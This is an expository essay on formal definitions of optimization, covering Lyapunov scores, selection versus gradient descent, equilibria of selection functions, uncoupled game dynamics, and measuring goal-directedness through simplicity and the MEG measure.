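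If wins outweigh losses, the recurrent set consists of the even mixture and the edges of the triangle, and the product r · p · s rises everywhere else. If wins and losses are equal, the whole triangle is recurrent and Conley's function never rises.

A score can sometimes exist even when the recurrent set fills the whole space. On a circular conveyor belt with one broken stretch that doesn't move, a box travels round to the broken stretch and stops. Enough tiny nudges would take it across and let it start again, so every position is chain recurrent. Yet a score can rise along the moving part of the belt and fall back gradually over the broken part, so that it rises wherever the box moves by itself. Bernardi and colleagues use a similar example to introduce strong chain recurrence, which requires the total length of the jumps to be arbitrarily small. Crossing the broken stretch takes jumps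 that add up to its full length, so positions on the moving part aren't strongly chain recurrent.

A process therefore cannot keep improving a score as it travels around a loop. Outside the recurrent set, there is always a score that it improves. Some points belong to the recurrent set only because small jumps could close a loop through them. At these points the process may still improve some score, even though Conley's function stays constant along its path.

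### Why a score built from the process explains little

Conley's theorem implies that many systems have a score, including a cup of cooling tea and a ball coming to rest. Conley's construction of the score also shows that we learn little about a system from knowing that it has one.

Start with an attractor A and the set A* of states from which the process never approaches it. Define

ℓ(x) = distance to A / (distance to A + distance to A*)

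This function is 0 on A and 1 on A*, but it can rise on the way to A. We therefore replace its value at x with the highest value it reaches from x onwards, then take a weighted average of the result over the whole future of x, with later times counting less. This average falls steadily along every path from A* to A. Adding up these averages for all the attractors, with a weight of 1/3ⁿ for the nth, gives one function for the whole system, and reversing its sign gives the score.

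Calculating a state's score this way requires knowing where that state leads, so the score can't explain why the process goes there. The function V that reproduced any choice rule had the same defect. Conley's theorem at least excludes some processes, whereas V excluded none.

The score isn't unique either. A room with a thermostat set to 20 degrees gets closer to 20 from either side, so the negative of its distance from 20 is a score. This score ranks a room at 15 degrees above one at 26. If degrees above 20 count half as much, the room at 26 ranks higher, and the score still rises as the room approaches 20. The process doesn't determine which of the two temperatures is better, because neither leads to the other. *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative* (2021) proves that one can choose in advance how fast such a score changes along the paths of a process.

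A score explains more when it can be found without running the process. The loss in a gradient descent program is written in the code, and a biologist can measure constant fitness by counting offspring. Such a score can be used to predict the outcome from a new starting point, or after a change to the loss or the environment, whereas a score built from old runs must be rebuilt after every change.

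### Whether selection and gradient descent are equivalent

Both processes improve things by small local changes without planning ahead, and some writers claim that they are mathematically equivalent. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) calls one equation from genetics "literally gradient ascent". The equation, due to Russell Lande, is

Δz̄ = G · ∇ ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of average traits in the population, W̄ is mean fitness, and G describes how the traits vary and how they vary together. If selection favours height alone, but tall animals tend to inherit greater weight, average weight will also rise. Mean fitness then increases, but the average traits do not change in the direction of steepest increase in ordinary coordinates.

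A different argument starts from mutation. Suppose a parent has a genome x made of continuous numbers, and a mutation adds a small random change m that is equally likely to go in any direction. The mutant replaces the parent with a probability S(Δ) that increases smoothly with its advantage Δ = f(x + m) − f(x), where f is a fixed fitness function. For tiny mutations, Δ is approximately m · ∇f(x), and S(Δ) is approximately S(0) + S′(0) · Δ. Mutations in opposite directions cancel out, except that the uphill ones succeed slightly more often. The average successful step is therefore

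σ² · (S′(0)/S(0)) · ∇f(x)

where σ² is the variance of the mutations in each direction. On average, the population moves straight up the gradient.

Critics accept this calculation but object to calling it an equivalence with stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a random sample of the data, so its noise comes from the sampling. This can make the noise in different parameters correlated. For example, if every item of data pushes one parameter by some amount and a second parameter by twice as much in the same direction, the second will always move twice as far as the first. The mutation model lacks this correlation because the two numbers change independently. Adding a randomly varying environment might produce correlated changes, but the new model would need its own proof.

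The two also differ in step size. Stochastic gradient descent multiplies its gradient estimate by a number that doesn't depend on the gradient, so its steps shrink as the slope flattens. In the mutation model, whether steps shrink depends on how selection works. If every improvement succeeds and every harmful mutation fails, S jumps at zero instead of rising smoothly, and the average successful step is as long on a gentle slope as on a steep one.

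The argument also holds only if mutations are infinitesimal. On the loss with two valleys, gradient descent stays at 0.96 once it gets there. A large mutation could land near −1.04, where the loss is lower, and selection could keep it. Real selection can therefore respond to differences in loss that the local slope does not reflect.

Defenders reply that engineers also vary the noise and the step size, and still regard the results as one family of methods. Critics answer that engineers invent new variants because the differences matter. They add that the average step is bound to follow the gradient if mutations are tiny and equally likely in all directions, because only the gradient then distinguishes one direction from another. If following the gradient on average were enough for equivalence, almost any method that makes small trial changes would be equivalent to gradient descent.

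The critics are right about the word "equivalent", since the argument shows only that the average directions agree. A stronger result may hold for particular models. *Direct From Darwin* reports that Kucharavy and colleagues turned a model from population genetics into a class of algorithms and proved that these match stochastic gradient descent exactly in a limit. But those algorithms have a fixed objective. In nature, fitness can also depend on the population, so selection can cycle, which gradient descent with small steps on a fixed loss cannot do.

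*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) looks for what the two processes have in common at a more general level, starting from Price's equation for evolutionary change. In Paternotte's simplified form, the change in a trait's average is the covariance between trait and fitness, divided by mean fitness. *Direct From Darwin* calls the Price equation foundational but tautological. An equation that is true by definition can help organise a comparison, but it can't show that a process increases any score.

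### Whether evolution searches for an objective

Hubinger and colleagues count evolution as an optimizer, but critics doubt that it meets the group's own definition, which requires an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. The critics point out that no separate system does the searching, that nothing in nature represents fitness, and that evolution can go in circles and so has no fixed goal.

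The first objection has little force if the whole population counts as the system. The second is correct about the wording of the definition, but it also excludes some ordinary calculations. For example, a program can find 1/√x by repeating a single update:

y_next = y · (1.5 − x · y²/2)

With x = 4 and a first guess of 0.4, the update gives 0.472, then 0.498, and soon 0.5. Each update is one step of Newton's method, with the algebra done in advance. It reduces the distance between x and 1/y², but the program never calculates or stores this error. Adding code to calculate it wouldn't change the program's answers, so it would be odd if doing so turned the program into an optimizer.

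Whether an optimizer can cycle is a separate question from whether it represents its objective explicitly. A program that learns chess by playing against itself has an explicit objective, checkmate, but its opponent changes as it learns, so its strategies could in principle cycle. Natural selection with constant fitness never cycles, even though its objective isn't written down anywhere.

Even the objective that people usually attribute to evolution, inclusive fitness, is uncertain. An individual's inclusive fitness is its own fitness plus its effects on its relatives' fitness, weighted by how closely they are related. By Hamilton's rule, an altruistic act that lowers the actor's fitness by 1 and raises a full sibling's by 3 will spread, because half of 3 is more than 1, but the same act towards random strangers will die out. This suggests that selection produces individuals that act as if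 maximising inclusive fitness. But Paternotte reports that Alan Grafen's proof of this requires the effects of different individuals to be additive, and that Laurent Lehmann and François Rousset found many other quantities that individuals could equally be said to maximise.

One possible repair is to require an objective that an observer can work out from the update rule without simulating the whole run. The square-root update and selection with constant fitness would then qualify. A population cycling in rock-paper-scissors would not, because it has no objective.

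## What several optimizers do together

Whether a group of optimizers is an optimizer of the same kind as its members depends on the formal account. A group of selection functions, which are rules that take a task and return the acceptable options, is itself a selection function, but a group of maximisers often isn't a maximiser. Two people who each maximise a score can fail to maximise anything together. Similarly, a population of rock-paper-scissors players who all want to win can keep cycling through the same moves, with no objective of its own.

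### Equilibrium without maximising

Suppose Rosa picks an option from a set X while Carl picks one from a set Y. A game is a function g that gives the payoff g(x, y) of each pair of options. The payoff may be a pair of numbers, one for each player, or any other description of the result. Once Carl has chosen y, Rosa faces an ordinary task, g(–, y), which gives a payoff for each of her options. Carl likewise faces the task g(x, –). If Rosa's selection function is ε and Carl's is δ, the pair (x, y) is an equilibrium when

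x is in ε(g(–, y)) and y is in δ(g(x, –))

In other words, each player's option is acceptable given the other's. If both players maximise their own score, the pair of options is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own option.

The function that takes a game and returns its equilibria has the type

(X × Y → R) → P(X × Y)

so it is a selection function whose options are pairs. *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* calls it the Nash sum of the two players' rules. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021), in *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, had already defined the same operation as the Nash product. More players can join in the same way, and the order in which they join doesn't affect the equilibria.

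The players don't have to be maximisers. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects, with these payoffs (Rosa's first):

| | Carl cooperates | Carl defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Rosa defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting gains a player one point whatever the other does, two maximisers both defect. Suppose instead that both players are satisficers who accept any option that gives them at least 2 points, or the best available option if none does. They accept either option against a cooperator but only defecting against a defector, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If one player is a satisficer and the other a maximiser, only mutual defection is an equilibrium.

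### What a pair of maximisers loses

When two maximisers play the prisoner's dilemma, they get 1 each although they could have had 2 each, so together they don't maximise either player's payoff or the total. A score that ranks (1, 1) above the other three pairs of payoffs would fit this result, but no score on payoffs fits what they do in every game. Suppose we swap (0, 3) and (3, 0) in the table, so that a player who cooperates alone gets 3 and a player who defects alone gets 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium gives (2, 2). Both games have the same four attainable pairs of payoffs, so any score on payoffs has the same maximum in both, but the players end up with different payoffs. The pair therefore violates the assumption that only attainable payoffs count, although each player satisfies it alone.

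This analysis assumes that Rosa can change her option while Carl's stays the same. Nardo also considers players who are exact copies, which makes Rosa's choice evidence that Carl will choose the same. If her task reflects this evidence, she compares (2, 2) with (1, 1) and cooperates. Nardo presents this variant as speculative, but it shows that the equilibria depend on what we assume changes with a player's choice.

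In matching pennies, both players show a coin. Rosa wins if the two sides match, and Carl wins if they don't:

| | Carl shows heads | Carl shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Rosa shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Carl would rather have shown the other side if the coins match, and Rosa would if they don't. No pair of options is an equilibrium, so the Nash sum returns the empty set, even though each player's own rule never does. Nardo therefore allows selection functions to return the empty set, despite regarding an empty set as a failure of the model.

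Randomising solves the problem in this game, because the players are in equilibrium when each shows heads half the time. John Nash proved that maximisers who can randomise always have an equilibrium in games with finitely many players and options. *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (Hedges, 2013) extended the proof to players described by quantifiers, which are rules that return acceptable payoffs instead of options. The general argument assumes, among other things, that an average of two acceptable payoffs is also acceptable.

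In Nardo's last example, two children, Angelica and Tommy, each have a cookie. If only Angelica is awake, she takes both cookies. If only Tommy is awake, he causes mayhem and gets them both into trouble.

| | Tommy awake | Tommy asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Angelica awake | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Angelica asleep | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are the same whether both children are awake or both are asleep, but only the first case is an equilibrium. When both are awake, Angelica would drop to −1 if she alone fell asleep, and Tommy would drop to 0 if he alone did. When both are asleep, Angelica could get 2 by waking up. The pair therefore violates the assumption that only payoff counts, although each child cares only about payoffs. This is possible because whether a cell is an equilibrium depends on the other payoffs in its row and column, which can differ for two cells with the same payoffs.

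### Whether groups favour selection functions

If we want every group of optimizers to be an optimizer, these examples rule out several narrower definitions. A utility function or a ranking of payoffs can't describe the pair in the prisoner's dilemma. A quantifier can't describe the two children, because it can only return (1, 1) as acceptable, and that doesn't distinguish both being awake from both being asleep.

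Quantifiers can also give the wrong equilibria when a player cares about more than the payoff. Suppose the judge who only wants to vote for the winner votes for Bob, while two judges who prefer Ann vote for her. Ann wins whatever he does, so her victory is an acceptable payoff for him, and these votes count as an equilibrium if we ask only whether each player accepts the payoff. But he has voted for the loser and would rather switch. Hedges and colleagues argue that in such cases we should ask whether each player accepts the option they chose. They prove that every equilibrium by this standard is also one by the payoff standard, and that the two standards agree if every player cares only about the payoff.

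A commenter on Nardo's post asked whether it is trivial that a group of selection functions forms another selection function. Nardo agreed that it is mathematically trivial, but said it motivates the definition of an optimizer, because definitions and theorems about several players then reduce to the one-player case.

The commenter is right about the result itself. Even a procedure that returns the pairs both players like least has the required type, so the result isn't evidence that a group in equilibrium is optimizing.

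The three failures are more informative, since they show that a group can fail a narrower definition even when every member meets it. But we still don't have to count every selection function as an optimizer. We could count only maximizers and the groups they can form. Joining two such groups always gives another such group. This definition includes all three pairs above but excludes a lone chooser who accepts option B whatever the scores are.

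Treating a pair as one player can also mislead, because the pair doesn't behave like one person who controls both choices. Suppose Rosa and Carl each choose left or right. Each gets 1 if both choose left, 2 if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing left is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone, but one person making both choices would switch both to right. Capucci and colleagues give a similar example in which two of three players always get the same reward, and merging those two into one player removes an equilibrium.

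*Diegetic representation of feedback in open games* (Capucci, 2022) distinguishes coalitions from separate players by the feedback they receive. Members of a coalition see what would happen if they changed their options together, whereas separate players see only the effects of changing their own. Giving each member only their own part of the feedback is a standard way to break up a coalition, but there is no standard way to form one, because its members first have to agree on how to divide the payoffs.

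### Players who move in turn

If Carl sees Rosa's option before he chooses, he can plan a reply to each option she might pick. A subgame-perfect equilibrium consists of an option for Rosa and a plan for Carl. Carl's reply must be acceptable after every option Rosa could have chosen, and Rosa's option must be acceptable given his plan.

When each player's rule returns a single option, we can find such an equilibrium by working backwards. Carl's reply to x is f(x) = δ(g(x, –)). Rosa then treats his replies as fixed and chooses a = ε(h), where h is the task that gives each x the payoff g(x, f(x)). The players end up with the pair (a, f(a)). The same method works for any finite number of rounds.

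Working backwards is harder when the rules return sets, because Carl may be indifferent between replies that give Rosa different payoffs. *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2018) studies a method that first combines the payoffs of all Carl's acceptable replies into one. Suppose Rosa can keep money worth 1 to her or hand it to Carl, who gets a fee of 1 whether he returns 2 to her or nothing.

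There are two subgame-perfect outcomes. If Carl plans to return nothing, Rosa keeps the money. If he plans to return 2, she hands it over and gets 2. Handing it over and getting nothing isn't one of them, because Rosa would have done better to keep it. There are several ways to combine the payoffs of 0 and 2, and none of these gives the right answer:

- If we use the higher payoff, Rosa always hands the money over. This leaves out keeping it and wrongly includes getting nothing back.
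- If we use the lower payoff, Rosa always keeps the money. This leaves out getting 2.
- If we keep both payoffs as a set, we can let Rosa reject an option only when its best result is below another option's worst. She then accepts both options, which again wrongly includes getting nothing back.

Bolt and colleagues prove that the method returns exactly the subgame-perfect outcomes, for every second player and every game, only if the first player accepts the same options regardless of the task. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that no selection function of this kind computes the set of all such outcomes, but the theorem doesn't exclude first players who ignore the task. They also show that the method works for some other first players in games where the second player's indifference never affects what the first finds acceptable.

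The theorem is about this method of combining rules rather than the type, since the function from games to sets of subgame-perfect outcomes is still a selection function. With the rule that keeps payoffs as sets, the method instead computes the outcomes that remain after repeatedly removing any strategy that is certain to do worse than another, which game theorists already study.

### From equilibrium to movement

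Players could stop at an equilibrium, but they may never reach one. Hedges and colleagues describe two strangers who want to meet in New York and can each go to either Grand Central Terminal or the Empire State Building. Both going to the same place is an equilibrium, so the Nash sum returns two pairs of choices. If the strangers go to different places, their choices form a pair that the Nash sum did not return. Two people may fail to coordinate on one of several equilibria, a problem that a person choosing alone between two acceptable options doesn't have.

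Even players who can see each other's choices may never settle. Suppose both players in matching pennies repeatedly switch to the best reply to what the other has just shown. If they both start with heads, Carl switches to tails, then Rosa switches to tails, then Carl returns to heads, then Rosa does too, and the cycle repeats. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same rule leads to mutual defection in one step. The equilibria are the pairs of choices that the rule leaves unchanged, so a list of them doesn't show how players move from one pair to another.

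Players can also change their probabilities gradually. Let Rosa show heads with probability (1 + x)/2 and Carl with probability (1 + y)/2, so that x = 0 and y = 0 mean fair tosses. Rosa's expected payoff is then xy and Carl's is −xy. Under gradient play, which Heifetz and Peña (2025), in *Nash equilibria are extremely unstable in most games*, call gradient-ascent dynamics, each player changes their own number at a rate equal to the slope of their own payoff:

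x′ = y, y′ = −x

The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at a rate of 2xy − 2xy = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium forever. If Rosa shows heads too often, Carl moves towards tails. Rosa then follows him, and Carl moves back towards heads.

With separate steps of size α, the players move outwards instead. If both update at the same time, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + α². A step size of 0.1 doubles the distance about every 140 steps, until one player reaches a probability of 0 or 1. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it, whereas gradient descent on x² converges if the steps are small enough.

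### When a group climbs a score

In some games, the players' separate improvements all raise a single function. A game is called a potential game if it has a potential, which is a function Φ of all the players' options such that, whenever one player changes their option, Φ changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. If the players take turns improving their own payoffs, Φ rises every time. Φ also rises under gradient play, because the slope of each player's payoff in their own option equals the slope of Φ in that option.

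The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game. A player always gains exactly 1 by switching from cooperation to defection, so the potential Φ can be the number of players who defect. Two players who each maximise their own payoff therefore also maximise Φ, although neither wants Φ to be high.

Heifetz and Peña give an example with continuous options, where x and y could be the amounts of effort two people put in. One player's payoff is x(1 + y/4) − x²/2, and the other's is y(1 + x/4) − y²/2. The potential is

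Φ = x + y + xy/4 − x²/2 − y²/2

Gradient play leads to the highest point of Φ, where both efforts are 4/3 and each player gets 8/9. The group reliably optimizes Φ, so an observer can use Φ to predict where it will end up. But both players would prefer efforts of 2, which would give each of them 1.

Many games combine climbing with the rotation in matching pennies. Suppose that, near an equilibrium at x = y = 0, gradient play follows

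x′ = −cx + ay, y′ = bx − dy

Here a measures how much Carl's option affects the slope of Rosa's payoff, and b measures how much Rosa's affects Carl's. Let s = (a + b)/2 and r = (a − b)/2. We can then write the motion as the sum of two parts:

- Climbing: (−cx + sy, sx − dy), which follows the slope of the score sxy − cx²/2 − dy²/2.
- Rotating: (ry, −rx), which circles the equilibrium without getting closer to it.

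In a potential game, a equals b, so r is zero and there is no rotation. In matching pennies, a is 1, b is −1, and c and d are zero, so the motion is purely rotational.

Suppose we add a small penalty for departing from a fair toss, so that Rosa's payoff becomes xy − 0.05x² and Carl's becomes −xy − 0.05y². Now c and d are 0.1, and the players spiral in to the equilibrium. Simultaneous steps also converge if the step size is below about 0.198. In other games, the rotation can make the score fall for a while. Away from the equilibrium, a, b, c and d may vary from place to place, so the climbing parts need not all come from one score for the whole game.

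### Why no general rule leads to equilibrium

The failure of gradient play in matching pennies is one case of a more general problem. A rule is uncoupled if each player's movement depends on everyone's current options and on that player's own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with exactly one equilibrium.

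The theorem covers smooth rules in continuous time that depend only on the current state, and it requires convergence to be stable in a standard sense. It applies whether or not players try to improve their payoffs.

One proof uses a three-player game. Each player shows heads or tails, and Rosa wants to differ from Carl, Carl from Mia, and Mia from Rosa. A player gets 1 for differing and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, everyone shows heads half the time.

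Suppose Mia gets 1.1 instead of 1 for showing heads when Rosa shows tails. In the new equilibrium, Rosa shows heads with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4%, to keep Mia indifferent between heads and tails, while Carl and Mia stay at 50%. A rule that converges to this equilibrium must keep Rosa's probability fixed once all three players are there. But Rosa's payoffs are the same in both games, so if she is at 52.4% in the original game and the other two are at 50%, an uncoupled rule must keep her probability fixed there too.

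The same is true for other small changes to Mia's payoff, so in the original game a small displacement of Rosa alone never makes her move back. The same reasoning applies to Carl and Mia. If we add up how strongly each player's displacement affects that player's own movement, we get the rate at which a small set of starting points expands or shrinks. This rate would have to be negative for the equilibrium to be stable in the required sense, but it is zero.

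A coupled rule can easily succeed, for example by moving every player straight towards the equilibrium, but working out where the equilibrium is requires everyone's payoff functions. Some uncoupled rules also converge in special families of games, such as two-player potential games and two-player zero-sum games. In these families, as Hart and Mas-Colell point out, a player who knows their own payoffs also knows something about the other player's. Other uncoupled rules stay near equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving it.

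Using information about the other player's payoffs doesn't guarantee stability either. Heifetz and Peña analyse players who expect their opponent to adjust so as to keep the opponent's own payoff constant. To calculate Carl's expected adjustment, Rosa divides by the slope of Carl's payoff with respect to his own option. That slope is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so in most smooth games the rule is undefined there, and near it the players' speeds grow without limit. In the example with two efforts, some starting points lead instead to combinations where neither player can gain without the other losing.

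Uncoupled rules can converge to a weaker kind of equilibrium called a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal recommends an option to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. Drivers who obey a traffic light are an example. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half-jokingly, that there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium or in the process that leads to it.

A parallel result holds for markets, where an equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good. If each price adjusts without regard to conditions in the markets for other goods, no general rule guarantees that prices will reach an equilibrium. The existence of equilibrium prices is therefore not enough to show that a market's prices will reach them.

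## Whether what a system optimizes is a fact about the system

A market that never reaches an equilibrium still closes each day at some set of prices. An observer could rank those prices above all others and claim that the market was optimizing for them. The claim would fit the day's trading, but a similar claim would fit any other closing prices.

### A ranking made to fit the path

Suppose a lamp starts red, turns blue, then green, then white, and stays white. Suppose we also rank the four colours in order of appearance, with white at the top. If all four are equally likely under the baseline, the formula for bits of optimization gives red 0 bits, blue 0.42, green 1 and white 2. The lamp climbs the ranking at every step and ends with the highest possible number of bits.

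The lamp could have gone through its colours in 24 different orders, and for each order there is a ranking in which the lamp climbs from 0 bits to 2. If a path returns to an earlier state, no ranking can rise at every step, but an observer can still rank the last state highest. Altair raises this problem in *draft detecting optimization* and notes that it is worse when states vary continuously. Any single state then has a probability of zero, so a ranking with only the final state at the top gives the system infinitely many bits.

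Target sets and Lyapunov functions have a similar problem, because any lamp that goes through its colours and stops at one of them has both, whichever colour that is. In this case, white is a target set with all four colours as its basin, and the lamp still reaches white if someone switches it from green back to red. The number of steps left before white is a Lyapunov function, which falls from 3 to 0. These two claims are easier to prove false than the 2 bits, because they also cover what the lamp does later. If it turns from white to red and starts again, both claims are false, although reaching white still counted for 2 bits at the time.

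Altair thinks this paradox must be resolved before anyone accepts the bits formula as a good model of optimization. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* compares it to the argument that any series of choices maximises some utility function. The group doesn't consider it a serious challenge, but expects a good definition to clarify it.

One answer is that people who measure optimization usually have a goal in mind already. An engineer who wants white light can measure how reliably a lamp turns white without asking whether white is the lamp's own goal. This answer doesn't help someone who finds an unfamiliar machine and wants to know what it is optimizing.

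### Counting only short criteria

Altair's main answer comes from probability theory. A fair coin is as likely to produce 20 heads in a row as any other particular sequence of 20 flips, yet 20 heads make people suspect the coin. Suppose that before any flips, we assign a probability of 0.999 to the coin being fair and 0.0001 to it always landing heads. After 20 heads, Bayes' rule makes it about 105 times as probable that the coin always lands heads as that it is fair.

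We could explain a jumbled sequence by proposing a coin that always produces exactly that sequence. But there are about a million such coins, one for each sequence. If they share a prior probability of 0.0001 equally, the fair coin is still about 10,000 times as probable, given the sequence, as the coin that fits it. Like that coin, the lamp's ranking fits the path perfectly, but nobody had a reason beforehand to expect it rather than one of the other 23.

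Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs something, generalizes this. If hypotheses with longer programs get lower prior probabilities, a criterion is credible only if it is much shorter to describe than the behaviour it explains. Specifying the order of the lamp's colours, one of 24, takes log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. Specifying the ranking that fits them takes just as many, so the ranking saves nothing. A year of readings from a room with a thermostat fills thousands of lines, but the rule "closes half the gap to 20 degrees" and a list of disturbances can replace most of them.

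Altair applies this to changing systems by looking for final states with short descriptions. *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* (Dingle and Hutter, 2026) gives some support for this, arguing that under certain circumstances the best and worst solutions to a problem are more likely than others to be simple. The method is easiest to apply when the ranking has a simple best state, such as a room at 20 degrees. It works less well for Flint's example of a person who works to make money. As her balance grows from 500 to 7,391 and then 61,846, it takes longer to write down. The path has a simple pattern, since the balance keeps rising, but a test of final states would miss it.

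A short description doesn't prove that there is an optimizer, either. A blank memory chip and a planet's orbit both have very short descriptions. Altair expects an optimizer's criterion to be short if the optimizer stores it, because the optimizer is only part of the system. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a ball in a valley, which stores no criterion. The simplicity test rules out arbitrary rankings, but it also detects many patterns that have nothing to do with optimization. Altair also suggests checking whether the process keeps maximising the same function in other environments, and whether it contains a stored criterion, sensors, and parts that act on what the sensors detect.

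### Why simplicity can't separate goals from planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a limit on what simplicity can do. They consider an observer who wants to infer people's goals from their behaviour, although people often plan badly. A policy π gives a person's action in every situation. A reward R scores each action in each situation. A planner p takes a reward and returns a policy, much as a selection function takes a task and returns acceptable options. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if

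p(R) = π

Every reward is compatible with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward. Suppose a walker takes an umbrella exactly when it rains. At least four pairs fit this behaviour:

- Sensible: the walker wants to stay dry and keep her hands free when she can, and plans well.
- Reversed: she wants the opposite, and her planner picks the worst action for whatever she wants.
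- Habit: she wants nothing, and her planner returns this policy regardless.
- Literal: her reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

We can compare these pairs by their Kolmogorov complexity, K. Applying p to R turns a program for any compatible pair (p, R) into a program for π, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c, where c is small. A program for π can produce the habit pair or the literal pair with a few extra lines of code, so these two pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Converting the sensible pair to the reversed one takes only two changes of sign, so we can't use simplicity to tell a walker who wants to stay dry from one who wants to get wet and always plans backwards.

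The same inequality limits the simplicity test for optimizers. A combined description of a criterion and how a system pursues it determines the system's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. It can be much shorter than a plain list of what the system did, but so can a description that doesn't mention a goal.

More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The result depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character program. They therefore restrict the result to languages in which operations such as applying a planner or changing a sign take little code, which seems a mild requirement.

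They also argue that the pair most people would find reasonable is longer than the habit and literal pairs. It would have to specify, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and how much for wine. They only conjecture this, but simplicity fails to identify the right pair even if the others are just about as short.

People often agree about each other's goals, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. The two researchers call these normative assumptions, which concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Attributing a goal to a thermostat also requires one, because no record of temperatures would contradict someone who described it as trying to keep the room far from 20 degrees and failing every time.

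### Measuring goal-directedness

One way to supply such an assumption is to fix the planner. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* does this with softmax, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when they help us predict its behaviour. Its measure is called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision between n options with utilities U(x), where the system takes option x with probability π(x), it is

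MEG = max over β of Σ π(x) · [ln S(x) − ln(1/n)], summed over all options x

S is the softmax distribution with weights exp(β · U(x)), where β is the inverse temperature but can be zero or negative. Softmax has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given expected utility, so it adds no assumption about the system beyond that expected utility. The measure is how much better the best-fitting softmax predicts the behaviour than a uniform distribution does.

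Suppose a mouse can smell whether cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. Softmax matches the mouse at β = ln 2, which gives the two directions weights of 2 and ½. So

MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln ½ ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets 0.69, and one that moves at random gets 0. Doubling the utilities doesn't change these numbers, because β halves. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets 0.69, since consistent failure is as unlikely by chance as consistent success. So the measure doesn't distinguish wanting cheese from wanting to avoid it, though one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than random.

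When the utility function is unknown, the measure uses whichever function in some class gives the highest MEG. If utility can depend on the mouse's own movements, any mouse with a fixed habit gets the maximum, just as any path of the lamp fits some ranking. If utility can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, then cheese can only be better than no cheese, worse, or no different. The measure avoids the trivial answer only if someone chooses variables that exclude the system's own actions.

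Even then, the goal that fits best may not be the real one. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal on a 4-by-10 grid while wind pushed it towards a cliff. Enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four lowered the optimal policy's MEG for the true goal, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. But MEG for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal therefore fitted its behaviour better than the true one.

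The measure also works poorly for optimizers that don't resemble softmax. In the five-option example, a chooser that always takes A gets ln 5 ≈ 1.61. A second-best chooser, which takes only B or C, gets 0.32, even if it never departs from its rule. A low number can therefore mean either that the system has no goal or that it follows a rule unlike softmax.

### Whether such a measure shows more than fit

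Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. In some of their examples, pursuing a goal is indistinguishable from moving at random. They imagine a grid with no cheese, a stone in place of the mouse, and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. They accept that MEG is 0 for the grid with no cheese, but object that 0 is then also the highest value any behaviour could have.

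These examples are less damaging than they seem. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* treats MEG as evidence about a goal and warns that a lack of evidence doesn't mean there is no goal. If the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese, its movements can't be evidence that it wants cheese.

Their objection about how specific a goal is seems stronger. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now, or just to stop being hungry, and all of these goals predict the same moves in the grid. The experiment with the enlarged goal illustrates the same problem. More varied tests can rule out some of these goals, but one can always propose another that predicts different behavior only in situations nobody has tested.

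Looking inside the system may not be easier. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. Neither the linear nor the non-linear classifiers did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded in such networks. But the weights fully determine what a network does, so running it on a few examples would probably reveal its task. The classifiers' failure therefore doesn't show that the weights lack this information.

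One reply to their general conclusion is that we can compare how well different models fit. Orseau, McGill and Legg (*Agents and Devices*, 2018) describe a system either as a device, by stating how its outputs depend on its inputs, or as an agent, by stating what function it optimizes. They use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese in 16 out of 20 trials. That result is about 47 times as likely if the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 as if it moves at random. The mouse's MEG of 0.19 is the natural logarithm of 47, divided by 20.

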